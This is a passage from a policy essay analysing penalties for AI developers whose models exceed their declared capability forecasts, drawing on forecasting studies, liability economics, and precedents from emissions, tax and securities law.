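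The panel also forecast task length directly in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, almost 90% of the growth experts expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

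The forecast can't be given a final score until the end of December, but it looks too low. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update found task lengths doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of the year, about four times the experts' forecast. The 2026 AI Digest survey, which closed on January 25 according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, can also be scored then.

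### Surprises that affect every forecast at once

The FrontierMath forecast is almost perfect in the table but looks much less impressive when the responses are split by date. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. AI Digest notes that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among earlier respondents, who had answered only weeks before and were forecasting a year ahead.

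According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high. In doublings, the errors were roughly +3.5 and −0.8. The combined median was accurate because the two groups' errors happened to offset each other. In the running example, a developer that declared a score matching the earlier median would have owed about $350 million for a model that achieved the final result, while one declaring a few weeks later would have owed nothing.

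This was a common shock, and something similar happened in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both greatly exceeded its author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then did so again. A regulator that treated these as three independent signs of carelessness would largely be counting the same surprise three times.

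Faster progress in language models raised all four results in the tournament, so the results were not independent and their probabilities should not be multiplied. Multiplying them gives misleadingly small chances of about 1 in 32,000 from the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 from the experts'. A regulator that multiplied the chances of several developers' misses could easily conclude that honest developers were lying.

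Forecasters may also overreact to a shock. On January 14, 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. After METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, she decided her forecast was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. In November, as Faisal reports, METR found that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the result is 0.7 doublings above her January median and 1.3 below her revised guess. METR changed its set of tasks between the two estimates and the year isn't over, so her revision may still turn out right. But the pattern resembles the one after o3, when forecasters who had just seen a jump expected too much.

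A shock can affect some subjects and not others. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten other forecasts that Cotra had made in January. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, while progress in video and practical organization, such as planning a party, was roughly on track. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. If a regulator widened its allowance for every subject because of a surprise in mathematics, it would excuse misses that the surprise didn't cause.

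### The average, the time ahead and the tails

Forecasts don't seem to have a stable average bias that a regulator could subtract. The 2022 tournament participants expected too little progress. The *AI 2027* forecasters expected too much in 2025, and LEAP's experts appear to have expected too little in 2026. Different people made these forecasts, and people who answer surveys about AI are not typical. Half the respondents to the 2025 survey expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030. But Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy on the AI research benchmarks between those respondents and the ones who expected such machines later. A regulator would need a record of developers' own forecasts to know whether they tend to be too high or too low.

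The error should grow with the time between forecast and test, but the studies measure things too different to show how fast. Task length gives some idea of the error's size. Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, as Cotra notes, but in 2025 alone they doubled roughly every 3.5 months, or 3.4 times a year. A forecaster who extrapolates the wrong rate will be off by about 0.4 doublings after three months and 1.5 after a year. Better testing would not remove this uncertainty, because the difference between the rates probably reflects a real change in the pace of progress. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis.

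A simple model separates the sources of error. If T is the time ahead in years,

variance = m² + a²T + g²T²

Here m is measurement error, which does not depend on T. Independent surprises contribute a²T, and uncertainty about the underlying rate of progress contributes g²T², because a wrong rate adds the same error every month. If m = 0.5 (from the earlier estimate of test noise), g = 0.75 (half the gap between the two rates) and a = 0.5 (an invented value), the standard deviation is 0.7 doublings at six months, 1.0 at one year and 1.7 at two years. So a developer should make its declaration as late as possible while still leaving time to put the precautions in place.

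It is harder to estimate how often forecasts miss by a lot. In the 2025 survey, people could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, which is reasonably close to 80%, but on revenue only 58% did. More than a hundred people answered each question, but each question had only one result, so these figures are weak evidence of how often large surprises occur.

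Common shocks are a good reason to expect more large misses than a bell curve would produce. As an invented example, suppose that in nine years out of ten, errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. In the tenth year, a new training method adds two doublings to everyone's error. Overall, the average error is 0.2 doublings, and the standard deviation is exactly 1, the same as in the running example.

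| Miss of at least | Bell curve in the running example | With a shock one year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 16% | 18% |
| 2 doublings | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| 3 doublings | 0.13% | 1.1% |

The two distributions hardly differ at one doubling. At three doublings, an honest miss is about eight times as likely in the version with shocks. In that version, nine out of ten misses of two doublings or more happen in a shock year, when many developers are likely to miss at once. A regulator that knew only the standard deviation would misjudge both how likely large misses are and how much they cluster.

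### Is one doubling a plausible spread?

The table below puts the estimates on one scale. For the training studies, it shows the average error multiplied by 1.25, which converts it to a standard deviation if errors follow a bell curve.

| Evidence | How far ahead | Rough standard deviation in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller runs, same recipe | Up to 6.7 times the computing | 0.2 |
| The same, with four times the error for new model families | Not applicable | 0.8 |
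| One expert's stated range for task length | About a year | 0.8 |
| Poll of METR staff on task length | To the end of 2026 | 1.0 |
| Median survey forecasts on four benchmarks | About a year | 1.3 |

The expert's range is the one Cotra gave in January. In a bell curve, the 20th and 80th percentiles each lie 0.84 standard deviations from the middle, so a range of 15 to 40 hours implies a standard deviation of log₂(40/15) / 1.68, or about 0.84 doublings.

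The poll comes from a comment on *Best METR time horizons in 2026*, a prediction-market page. Ten to twelve METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the longest 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. A bell curve that matches both figures has a median of about 22 hours and a standard deviation of 0.98 doublings. The poll is informal, but its respondents know the measure better than almost anyone. Like Cotra's range, however, it measures how uncertain the forecasters felt, and people are often overconfident.

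The last row shows the size of the errors, whether the forecasts were too high or too low. But it is based on four results and an invented slope. It also uses the median of hundreds of forecasts, which is usually more accurate than one person's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median improved accuracy considerably in the 2022 tournament.

A developer forecasting its own model has some advantages over everyone in these surveys because it knows its computing budget, its planned changes and the results of its trial runs. However, the survey questions are about the best model from any company, so if one company's training run disappoints, another's may make up for it. A developer's declaration covers a single model, so good or bad luck in that model's training run has its full effect on the forecast's error.

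One doubling is therefore a plausible standard deviation for a forecast made about a year before the test. It is probably too wide if the developer repeats a familiar training method at a somewhat larger scale and tests the model within six months. In that case, 0.5 to 0.7 doublings might be enough. One doubling may well be too narrow for a run that depends on a new training method. The assumption that forecast errors follow a bell curve is harder to defend than the width, because a method that surprises one developer will often surprise the others in the same year.

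## Strict liability for every unit of excess capability

If the errors of honest forecasts have a spread of about one doubling, honest developers will miss often. Under strict liability they pay every time, at a fixed rate:

penalty = rate × miss

Under strict liability, a developer that ran fifty trial models owes the same penalty as one that guessed if their models exceed their forecasts by the same amount. This makes the rule easy to administer, but it is hard to justify unless the penalty improves what developers do before training, which depends on how much they can expect to pay.

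### What honest and shading developers pay

Suppose a developer declares s doublings less than its median forecast, and its errors follow a bell curve with a spread of σ. The average miss, counting a result below the declaration as zero, is

average miss = s × Φ(s/σ) + σ × φ(s/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and φ(x) is the height of the curve at x. The first term is the shading multiplied by the chance that the model exceeds its declaration. The second is what luck adds in those cases. With the running example's spread of 1 and its rate of $100 million per doubling, the averages are:

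| Declaration | First term | Second term | Average miss | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median forecast (s = 0) | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 | $39.9 million |
| One doubling less (s = 1) | 0.841 | 0.242 | 1.083 | $108.3 million |

Understating the forecast by one doubling therefore adds $68.4 million to the average penalty and saves $20 million in duties, so the developer expects to lose $48.4 million.

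The extra penalty is less than $100 million because the shading developer sometimes has a disappointing run and escapes punishment, while the honest one sometimes pays. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) show in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that both kinds of error weaken deterrence under any rule. Letting off the guilty lowers the expected penalty for a violation, and punishing the innocent reduces the benefit of complying.

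The honest developer's average penalty also depends on its spread. With a spread of 0.5 doublings, it would pay an average of $19.9 million, half as much. Cutting the spread from 1.0 to 0.7 would save a developer $12 million per model, so it would be willing to spend up to that amount on extra trial runs, even if no regulator could judge whether the runs were any good.

### Why charge a developer that was careful

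The classic argument comes from accident law. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) asks how liability affects motorists who sometimes hit pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, a motorist who drives carefully pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so he has no reason to avoid driving on a whim. Under strict liability he pays for every accident, so he drives carefully and takes only trips that are worth more to him than the harm he can expect to cause.

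Polinsky and Shavell put this in equations. Let r be the amount of the activity, U(r) its benefit to the person doing it, x the cost of precautions for each unit of activity, q(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm. Under either rule the person chooses the best level of precaution, x*. But the amount of activity differs:

strict liability: U′(r) = x* + q(x*)h

fault-based liability: U′(r) = x*

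U′(r) is the benefit of one more unit of activity. The fault rule leaves out q(x*)h, the harm still expected after precautions x*, so people do too much of the activity.

For a developer, the activity is training models whose capabilities are hard to predict. Suppose a run with an untried method would earn the developer $30 million after paying for all its precautions, but the risk of a surprise would impose $40 million of expected harm on others (both figures are invented). If the developer forecast carefully, it owes nothing under a fault rule and goes ahead, although society as a whole loses $10 million. An average penalty of $40 million would lead it to drop the run, or to wait until small trials had made the result more predictable.

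Strict liability also covers conduct that a fault rule leaves out. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an inspector can see a factory's smokestack scrubber but can't easily tell how well the factory cleans it. The equivalent for a forecast is how hard the staff looked for signs that their extrapolation was wrong.

Ramakrishnan disputes this argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article on damages for injuries caused by AI. The article argues that courts can treat the decision to release a dangerous model as careless in itself, so a negligence rule can also regulate the level of activity. That seems right for lawsuits over injuries. It helps less with forecasts, because a fault test for a declaration would penalize only careless forecasting, and a developer can carefully forecast a run that it should never have started.

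Ramakrishnan also argues that AI models bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer, so a developer that bears all the harm but receives only part of the benefit will do too little development. This is a serious objection to strict liability for everything a model does, but a penalty for exceeding a forecast is narrower. A developer can build as capable a model as it likes without penalty if it declares enough capability beforehand and takes on the corresponding duties. The penalty would still suppress some useful research, because the most original training methods are often the hardest to forecast.

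### Setting the rate

The standard formula for a fine divides the harm by the probability of catching the offender:

fine = h / p

Polinsky and Shavell trace the economic theory of law enforcement to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and say the economist Gary Becker revived it in 1968. Someone who expects to pay a fine f with probability p will break a rule only if he gains more than the expected fine, pf. If pf equals the harm, he will break the rule only when his gain exceeds the harm.

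In this case the harm is the extra risk of running a model with precautions designed for a weaker one. If each undeclared doubling adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 billion disaster, the expected harm is $50 million per doubling. A regulator that measures and charges only half of all misses should then set the rate at $100 million per doubling, as in the running example.

Nobody knows the real figures, and the probability of a disaster is particularly hard to estimate. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that expected harm can be much harder to calculate than harm that has already occurred. A regulator could instead base the rate on the developer's savings, which it can estimate from the cost of the duties. In the example, a developer that lowers its declaration below its median pays a larger penalty whenever the model exceeds the declaration, which happens at least half the time. Each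 doubling by which it lowers the declaration therefore costs it at least half the rate on average and saves it $20 million, so any rate above $40 million makes shading unprofitable if the regulator tests every model. But a rate based only on savings would be too low if the harm were large.

The formula also implies that a regulator can save money by testing fewer models and fining more heavily. For example, it could test one model in ten and charge $1 billion per doubling. The honest developer would still pay $39.9 million on average, but it would pay nothing 19 times in 20 and an average of about $800 million the other time. Polinsky and Shavell find that lower fines with more frequent checks are better when the people facing the fines dislike risk. Frontier models are few, and a test costs little compared with fines of this size, so there is no good reason to test only some models.

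### Flat fines, steps, lines and curves

The table compares a straight-line penalty with penalties of three other shapes, each set so that the honest developer still pays $39.9 million on average. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Shape | Miss of 0.5 | Miss of 1.5 | Miss of 2.5 | Average if shaded by one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fine for any miss | 80 | 80 | 80 | 67 |
| Steps, rising after each full doubling | 58 | 117 | 175 | 89 |
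| Straight line | 50 | 150 | 250 | 108 |
| Curve, rising with the square of the miss | 20 | 180 | 499 | 154 |

Suppose a developer finds partway through training that its model is already one doubling above its declaration, and that another doubling would add $60 million in profit. Under the flat fine, it already owes $80 million and would owe nothing more for the second doubling, so it has no reason to stop, or to file a new declaration and take on the heavier duties before continuing. Under the straight-line penalty, the second doubling would add $100 million to the fine, which is more than the extra profit.

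Economists call this effect marginal deterrence. A penalty that rises with the harm gives people who have already broken a rule a reason not to do more harm. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate it with a polluter whose waste does $100 of damage per gallon. If the expected fine rises from $100 for one gallon to $500 for five, the polluter has the right incentive at every gallon. They also warn that to make a schedule steep, a government may have to set the penalties for small violations so low that too many people commit them.

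Under the curve in the table, the uncertainty that makes honest developers pay penalties also makes small-scale shading unprofitable. A miss of a tenth of a doubling costs only $0.8 million, while shading by that amount saves $2 million, so developers who knew exactly how their models would turn out would all shade a little. But because developers don't know this, shading a little also makes every large, expensive miss slightly larger, which raises a developer's average penalty by $6.8 million.

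Stepped penalties provide marginal deterrence only at the boundaries between steps. A developer at 1.1 doublings can go to 1.9 without increasing its penalty. As with risk tiers, a tiny measurement error near a boundary can add $58 million to the penalty.

On these figures, the curve looks best because it costs the shading developer most for the same burden on the honest one. It makes sense to concentrate the penalty on large misses, since they are stronger evidence of shading. However, this advantage depends on forecast errors following a bell curve. In the earlier invented example, a new training method adds two doublings to everyone's error one year in ten. An honest developer would then pay $32 million on average in an ordinary year and $200 million in a shock year on the straight line, compared with $26 million and $370 million on the curve. A regulator that doesn't know how common such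 shocks are is safer with the straight line, unless it has good evidence that harm rises faster than the number of doublings.

### Penalties on truck engines

The United States has charged truck-engine manufacturers in this way since the 1980s. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's draft technical document *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), Congress feared in 1977 that strict new emission standards would drive slower manufacturers out of business, so it added section 206(g) to the Clean Air Act. That section lets a manufacturer sell engines that exceed a standard if it pays a "nonconformance penalty" on each one. The penalty must reflect how far the engine exceeds the standard, increase over time, and leave manufacturers that comply at no competitive disadvantage.

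The detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonconformance Penalties for Gasoline-Fueled and Diesel Heavy-Duty Engines and Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (1985), as amended since. Under the main sampling plan, the manufacturer tests 24 engines from its production line. The result at about the 60th percentile becomes the engine's "compliance level", which determines the penalty. If that level is above an upper limit, usually the previous emission standard, the manufacturer can't sell the engine, even by paying a penalty.

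EPA bases the penalty on what manufacturers save by not complying, not on the damage from the pollution. For the largest diesel engines of model year 2004, it put the cost of meeting the new standard at $6,810 per engine for an average manufacturer and $12,210 for one with unusually high costs. The penalty rose at $7,280 per gram (of pollutant per horsepower-hour) for roughly the first gram of excess, then at about $2,000 per gram, reaching $12,210 at the upper limit for emissions. The rate was higher at first because the last bit of pollution is the most expensive to remove, so a manufacturer that barely missed the standard had already saved a good part of the cost.

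In the 2012 version, the penalty rose almost exactly in proportion to the excess. According to EPA's *Nonconformance Penalties for On-Highway Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012), the standard for nitrogen oxides was 0.20 grams. A manufacturer owed $1,259 for an engine at 0.30 grams and $3,775 for one at the upper limit of 0.50, which had three times the excess. Only one company, Navistar, had asked to use the penalties. It had chosen a different technology from its competitors, failed to reach the standard with it, and announced that it would switch to theirs. EPA didn't have to decide whether Navistar's choice had been careless.

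This episode also shows how uncertain a rate based on costs can be. EPA first proposed $1,919 at the upper limit, then roughly doubled the figure, mainly because of new information about fuel and exhaust fluid prices. The costs of AI safety duties are much less well known.

The 2012 amounts no longer appear in the regulations, but the method may return. In July 2026 EPA proposed new penalties for certain diesel engines, starting with model year 2027. The proposal seems to follow the 2012 approach and formula, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman's note *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-Era Heavy-Duty Truck Rules*. A group of states and cities opposes the proposed rule, which would also weaken other requirements. In comments published by the California Attorney General (2026), they argue that it would increase pollution.

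Under this scheme, the government sets the standard, and an engine manufacturer doesn't have to predict anything. It can test an engine and work out what it will owe before selling many of them. If the penalty is too high, it can redesign the engine or stop production. An AI developer is judged against its own forecast, and learns whether the model exceeded it only after paying for training.

### The European charge on car fleets

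The European Union charges car manufacturers whose new cars emit too much carbon dioxide on average. From 2012 to 2018, under Regulation 443/2009, a manufacturer paid €5 per car for the first gram per kilometer above its target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. Since 2019, manufacturers have paid €95 per car for every gram above the target.

| Excess over the target | Charge per car, 2012–2018 | Charge per car since 2019 |
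|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | €5 | €95 |
| 2 grams | €20 | €190 |
| 3 grams | €45 | €285 |
| 4 grams | €140 | €380 |
| 10 grams | €710 | €950 |

A manufacturer selling a million cars a year at one gram over the target would have owed €5 million under the old schedule and would owe €95 million now. At ten grams over, the charge rose by only about a third. The change therefore mainly affected small misses, which had been nearly free while the industry was getting used to the targets. As with income tax, each higher rate in the old schedule applied only to the grams within its band, so the total never jumped at a boundary. An AI regulator could likewise charge low rates for small misses in the first few years, then a uniform rate once developers have a record of forecasts.

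Car manufacturers have much more control over their average emissions than AI developers have over their models' capabilities. They know the target years ahead and can track their average through the year. If it looks too high in the autumn, they can cut the price of electric cars. The average also covers every car they sell, so one unpopular model makes little difference. Manufacturers may pool their fleets, and in 2025 the EU also allowed them to average their results over 2025 to 2027. Neither pooling nor multi-year averaging would suit AI models. If a developer's first model exceeds its declaration by two doublings, a second model that falls short of its own declaration does not reduce the risk created by the first.

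### Luck, wealth and bankruptcy

The most natural objection to strict liability is that it punishes bad luck. Defenders of strict liability can answer that an honest developer knows its average penalty in advance and can budget for it, as a shop budgets for theft. This works only if what the developer actually pays is likely to be close to the average. In the running example, an honest developer's penalty on one model has an average of $39.9 million and a standard deviation of $58.4 million. Over 16 independent models, the standard deviation of the average penalty per model falls to $14.6 million. The developer would need more than 200 models to bring it down to a tenth of the $39.9 million average.

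No frontier developer trains nearly that many large models, and the models' forecast errors aren't independent. In a shock year, every model a developer trains is likely to miss its forecast, so training more that year gives little protection. The budgeting reply therefore works well for car fleets but poorly for AI. A more convincing argument is that the developer chose to start an unpredictable run, and the people exposed to the risk had no say in it. That justifies making the developer pay, but it doesn't imply that the developer did anything wrong, so a regulator shouldn't present such a penalty as proof of misconduct.

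Another complaint is that strict liability favors rich companies, which can pay and carry on. Becker's framework doesn't treat this as a fault. If the rate equals the harm, a company that pays and still profits has created more value than damage, however rich it is. But the rate could easily be too low, and the penalty would then amount to a cheap license, since being first with a new capability may be worth billions. The engine rules deal with this through the upper limit, which companies can't pay to exceed. A similar limit for AI could bar a developer from using a model that exceeds its declaration by, say, three doublings until the missing precautions are in place.

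Rich companies can also survive bad luck more easily. A single honest miss of two doublings, which happens about 2% of the time, could bankrupt a developer with one model and $150 million in the bank but would barely affect a large company.

Bankruptcy also weakens the penalty itself, as does a legal maximum. In either case, beyond some point a larger miss costs nothing more. The next table caps the example's penalty at $100 million and gives amounts in millions of dollars.

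| Doublings shaded | Duties saved | Average penalty, no cap | Average penalty, capped | Capped penalty minus savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 108.3 | 68.4 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 40 | 200.8 | 92.5 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 300.0 | 99.2 | 39.2 |
| 4 | 80 | 400.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 |

With the cap, understating the forecast by one, two or three doublings still loses money compared with honesty, but understating it by four is profitable. To prevent this, the cap has to exceed the most a developer could save by declaring the lowest possible level, plus what an honest developer pays on average. If that saving is $80 million, a cap of $120 million is just about enough. Under the $1 million to $3 million caps in current state AI laws, even the smallest lie in the table would be profitable.

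Ramakrishnan describes the same problem for injuries. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under a negligence rule, extra care might persuade a jury that it isn't liable, so it has a reason to choose the safer release. He concludes that strict liability often gives worse incentives than negligence when damages could exceed what the company owns.

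Most frontier developers could pay a penalty for missing a forecast, because it would be far smaller than the damages from a disaster. For small developers, the regulator could require a deposit before training. It should also be able to collect the penalty from a developer's parent company. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a fine falls on an agent who can't pay it, the agent and the company behind it together pay less than the full penalty.

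The last objection is about timing. Ramakrishnan considers liability after the event inadequate on its own for frontier AI, and calls for regulation that makes developers investigate and reduce risks beforehand. A forecast penalty has somewhat better timing than a lawsuit, because it falls due when the tester measures the model, whether or not anyone has been hurt. But it still comes after training, which is too late for some precautions, so the regulator should impose the missing duties as soon as it knows the result, even if the developer disputes the penalty.

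## Fault-based liability for careless or dishonest forecasts

Under fault-based liability, the regulator must prove both that the forecast missed and that the developer was at fault. If courts never erred, the honest developer in the running example would save the $39.9 million that strict liability costs it on average, and a developer that shaded its forecast would still pay for its misses. But courts do err, and fault is harder to establish than a miss, which a tester can find by measuring the model. To judge fault, a court has to reconstruct what the developer expected, and could have expected, before training began.

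### Negligence, recklessness and knowledge

Lawyers usually rank fault by what a person was aware of. A negligent person fails to take reasonable care, perhaps without noticing. A reckless person sees a serious risk of being wrong and goes ahead anyway. A person who knows that a statement is false is most at fault. The table shows how these levels apply to a developer that declares 16 hours.

| Level of fault | What the developer did | What the regulator has to prove |
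|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Extrapolated from two old models and ran no small trials, though its competitors do | A reasonable forecaster would have used a better method |
| Recklessness | Saw trial results pointing to 32 hours and declared 16 without looking into them | Someone responsible noticed the warning and disregarded it |
| Knowledge | Forecast 32 hours internally | The developer believed the higher figure |

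Ignoring data can involve different levels of fault. An engineer who overlooks a trial result is negligent, but a manager who reads it and files the lower forecast anyway is at least reckless.

The level that a legislature chooses makes a large practical difference. As introduced in February 2026, a bill called the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would excuse a developer from liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published its safety protocol and a transparency report. A merely negligent developer would owe nothing even after a disaster. (Illinois enacted a different law in July.)

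Negligence is the hardest level of fault to define for forecasts because it means falling short of an established professional practice, which capability forecasting hardly has. In the experiments at Apple described earlier, choosing one respectable equation over another roughly tripled the error, so each side in a lawsuit could probably find an expert to defend its equation. A regulator could instead publish minimum requirements, such as trial runs at stated sizes and a written reason for every manual adjustment. Developers would then know what they had to do, but some would do only the minimum.

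It can be hard to prove that a developer knew its forecast was wrong, because a large company rarely has a single forecast. The product team may plan around 32 hours while the research team expects 16, and neither is lying. The law would have to define the declared figure, for instance as the median of the forecast that managers used to approve the training run. It could also require the developer to attach any other forecast it had given to its board, investors or customers in the previous few months. A company that declared 16 hours after promising investors 32 would then need to explain the difference.

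### The evidence

To judge a forecast, a regulator would want the trial results, the code that fitted the curve, the planned changes to training, and any messages in which staff disputed the figure. It would also want the developer's earlier forecasts and their outcomes, since a developer whose forecasts are always too low is harder to believe.

Current AI laws give authorities some ways to get evidence that a forecast was careless or dishonest. The European Commission can demand documents and information from a provider of general-purpose AI, and can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. California requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years. The state also protects employees who report violations, but its new AI-specific protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the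 risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who fits scaling curves might have to rely on older, more general whistleblower law.

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor checks compliance with the Act, which doesn't require capability forecasts.

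None of these laws requires a developer to record how it made its forecast. US tax law has a rule of this kind for companies that sell goods to their own subsidiaries. Such a company sets the price itself, and the tax authority may later decide that an independent buyer would have paid a different price. Under Title 26 of the U.S. Code, the company can avoid the penalty for a large price adjustment if it has documents showing that it used a reasonable method. The documents must have existed when it filed its return, and it must hand them over within 30 days of a request. Without them, it can't claim reasonable cause.

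A forecasting law could copy this almost word for word. The developer would deposit a sealed file with the regulator on the day of its declaration, and nobody would open it unless the model exceeded its forecast. That would keep officials from seeing most trade secrets and stop the developer from writing a justification afterwards. A developer that deposited no file would lose the defence.

### The standards in current AI laws

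The three state laws on frontier AI already penalize some false statements, and all three include a fault test. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The law exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

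The exception applies only if a forecast was both honest and reasonable. It doesn't protect a developer that honestly believed a careless forecast, or one that expected 32 hours and declared 16, even if 16 would have been a reasonable figure for another developer to give. An earlier version of the bill was closer to strict liability. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exception among the later amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

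| Law | Fault test | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 101 | Requires intention or negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

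Of the three laws, only California's is in force in December 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). The amendments also lowered the state's maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to pay them.

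It's doubtful whether these rules would cover a forecast that understates a model's capability. A forecast that turns out wrong was not necessarily false when the developer made it, and a declared task length may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. A law on declared capability would have to settle both points explicitly.

The European rule is broader. The European Commission's *Article 101*, consolidated in July 2026, lets the Commission fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models or supplies incorrect information. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the amount. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, enough to cover the penalty for a miss of three doublings at the running example's rate.

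### Forecasts to investors

American companies often forecast their earnings, and shareholders often sue when the forecasts turn out wrong. In 1995 Congress gave companies a "safe harbor" against some of these suits. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a company is not liable in a private suit for a forward-looking statement if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" naming important factors that could change the result. It is also not liable if the plaintiff can't prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading.

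Because either condition is enough, a good warning may protect a forecast that the company knew to be false. The law article *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* argues that it does. But Pillsbury's *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful* explains that a warning about a "possible risk" doesn't count as meaningful if the company knows the risk is already occurring.

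Neither half of this rule suits capability declarations. Every developer would add a warning that its model might be more capable than expected, and the duty to forecast honestly would largely disappear. The knowledge test would excuse all careless forecasts. It would also excuse some dishonest ones, since a company could keep the higher internal forecast from its executives.

The safe harbor's leniency makes more sense for earnings forecasts than for capability forecasts. A company that fears lawsuits can stop forecasting, which leaves investors with less information, whereas an AI developer would have to declare a forecast before training. The safe harbor also applies only to private suits, so it is no precedent for excusing a false declaration to a regulator. It imposes no duty to update a forecast, but a capability law probably should, because a developer that learns halfway through training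 that its model has passed the declared level can still add precautions.

### Valuations in tax returns

Tax law is a closer model because its penalties depend on both the size of an error and fault. A taxpayer who misstates the value of property may owe a penalty on top of the unpaid tax, equal to 20% of that tax for a substantial error and 40% for a gross one. The law defines these errors as ratios, so they convert directly into doublings.

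| What the taxpayer got wrong | 20% penalty begins at | 40% penalty begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Property value, too high | 150% of the correct value (0.58 doublings) | 200% (1 doubling) |
| Price between related companies, too high or too low | 200% or 50% (1 doubling) | 400% or 25% (2 doublings) |
| Value of an estate or gift, too low | 65% (0.62 doublings) | 40% (1.32 doublings) |

The last row resembles shading most, since an heir who understates the value of an estate pays less tax.

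Fault matters mainly as a defence. Under section 6664 in the same part of the U.S. Code (2021), a taxpayer who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith generally owes no such penalty. The tax authority can therefore charge 20% by establishing the size of the error, without proving carelessness, and the taxpayer has to explain the error. For fraud, section 6663 raises the rate to 75%. A separate penalty applies to appraisers whose valuations lead to such errors.

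The schedule has awkward jumps. Suppose each extra dollar of claimed value saves 20 cents of tax (an invented rate) and the property is really worth $1 million. The penalty is about $40,000 for a claim of $1.99 million but $80,000 for a claim of $2 million. A penalty that rises in a straight line, like the one in the running example, avoids such jumps.

A larger difference is that a building had a value on the day its owner filed the return, which an appraiser can estimate from what similar buildings sold for at the time. A model's measured capability depends partly on luck, so it doesn't establish what the developer should have forecast. If a regulator presumed fault from any miss of one doubling, 16% of honest developers in the running example would have to prove their care. That may be acceptable if the sealed file makes care easy to prove, but in a disputed case someone still has to decide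 what a reasonable forecast would have been.

### Uncertain standards and the jump in liability

Developers can't know in advance exactly where a court will draw that line. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, examined how such uncertainty affects behavior. An earlier version of their model, published by Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, shows how it works. A company chooses a level of risk x, which brings it a benefit B(x) and causes expected harm L(x) to others. It doesn't know how much risk the court will allow, only the probability F(x) that x will prove too much. If the court finds it liable, it pays for all the harm, so on average it gains

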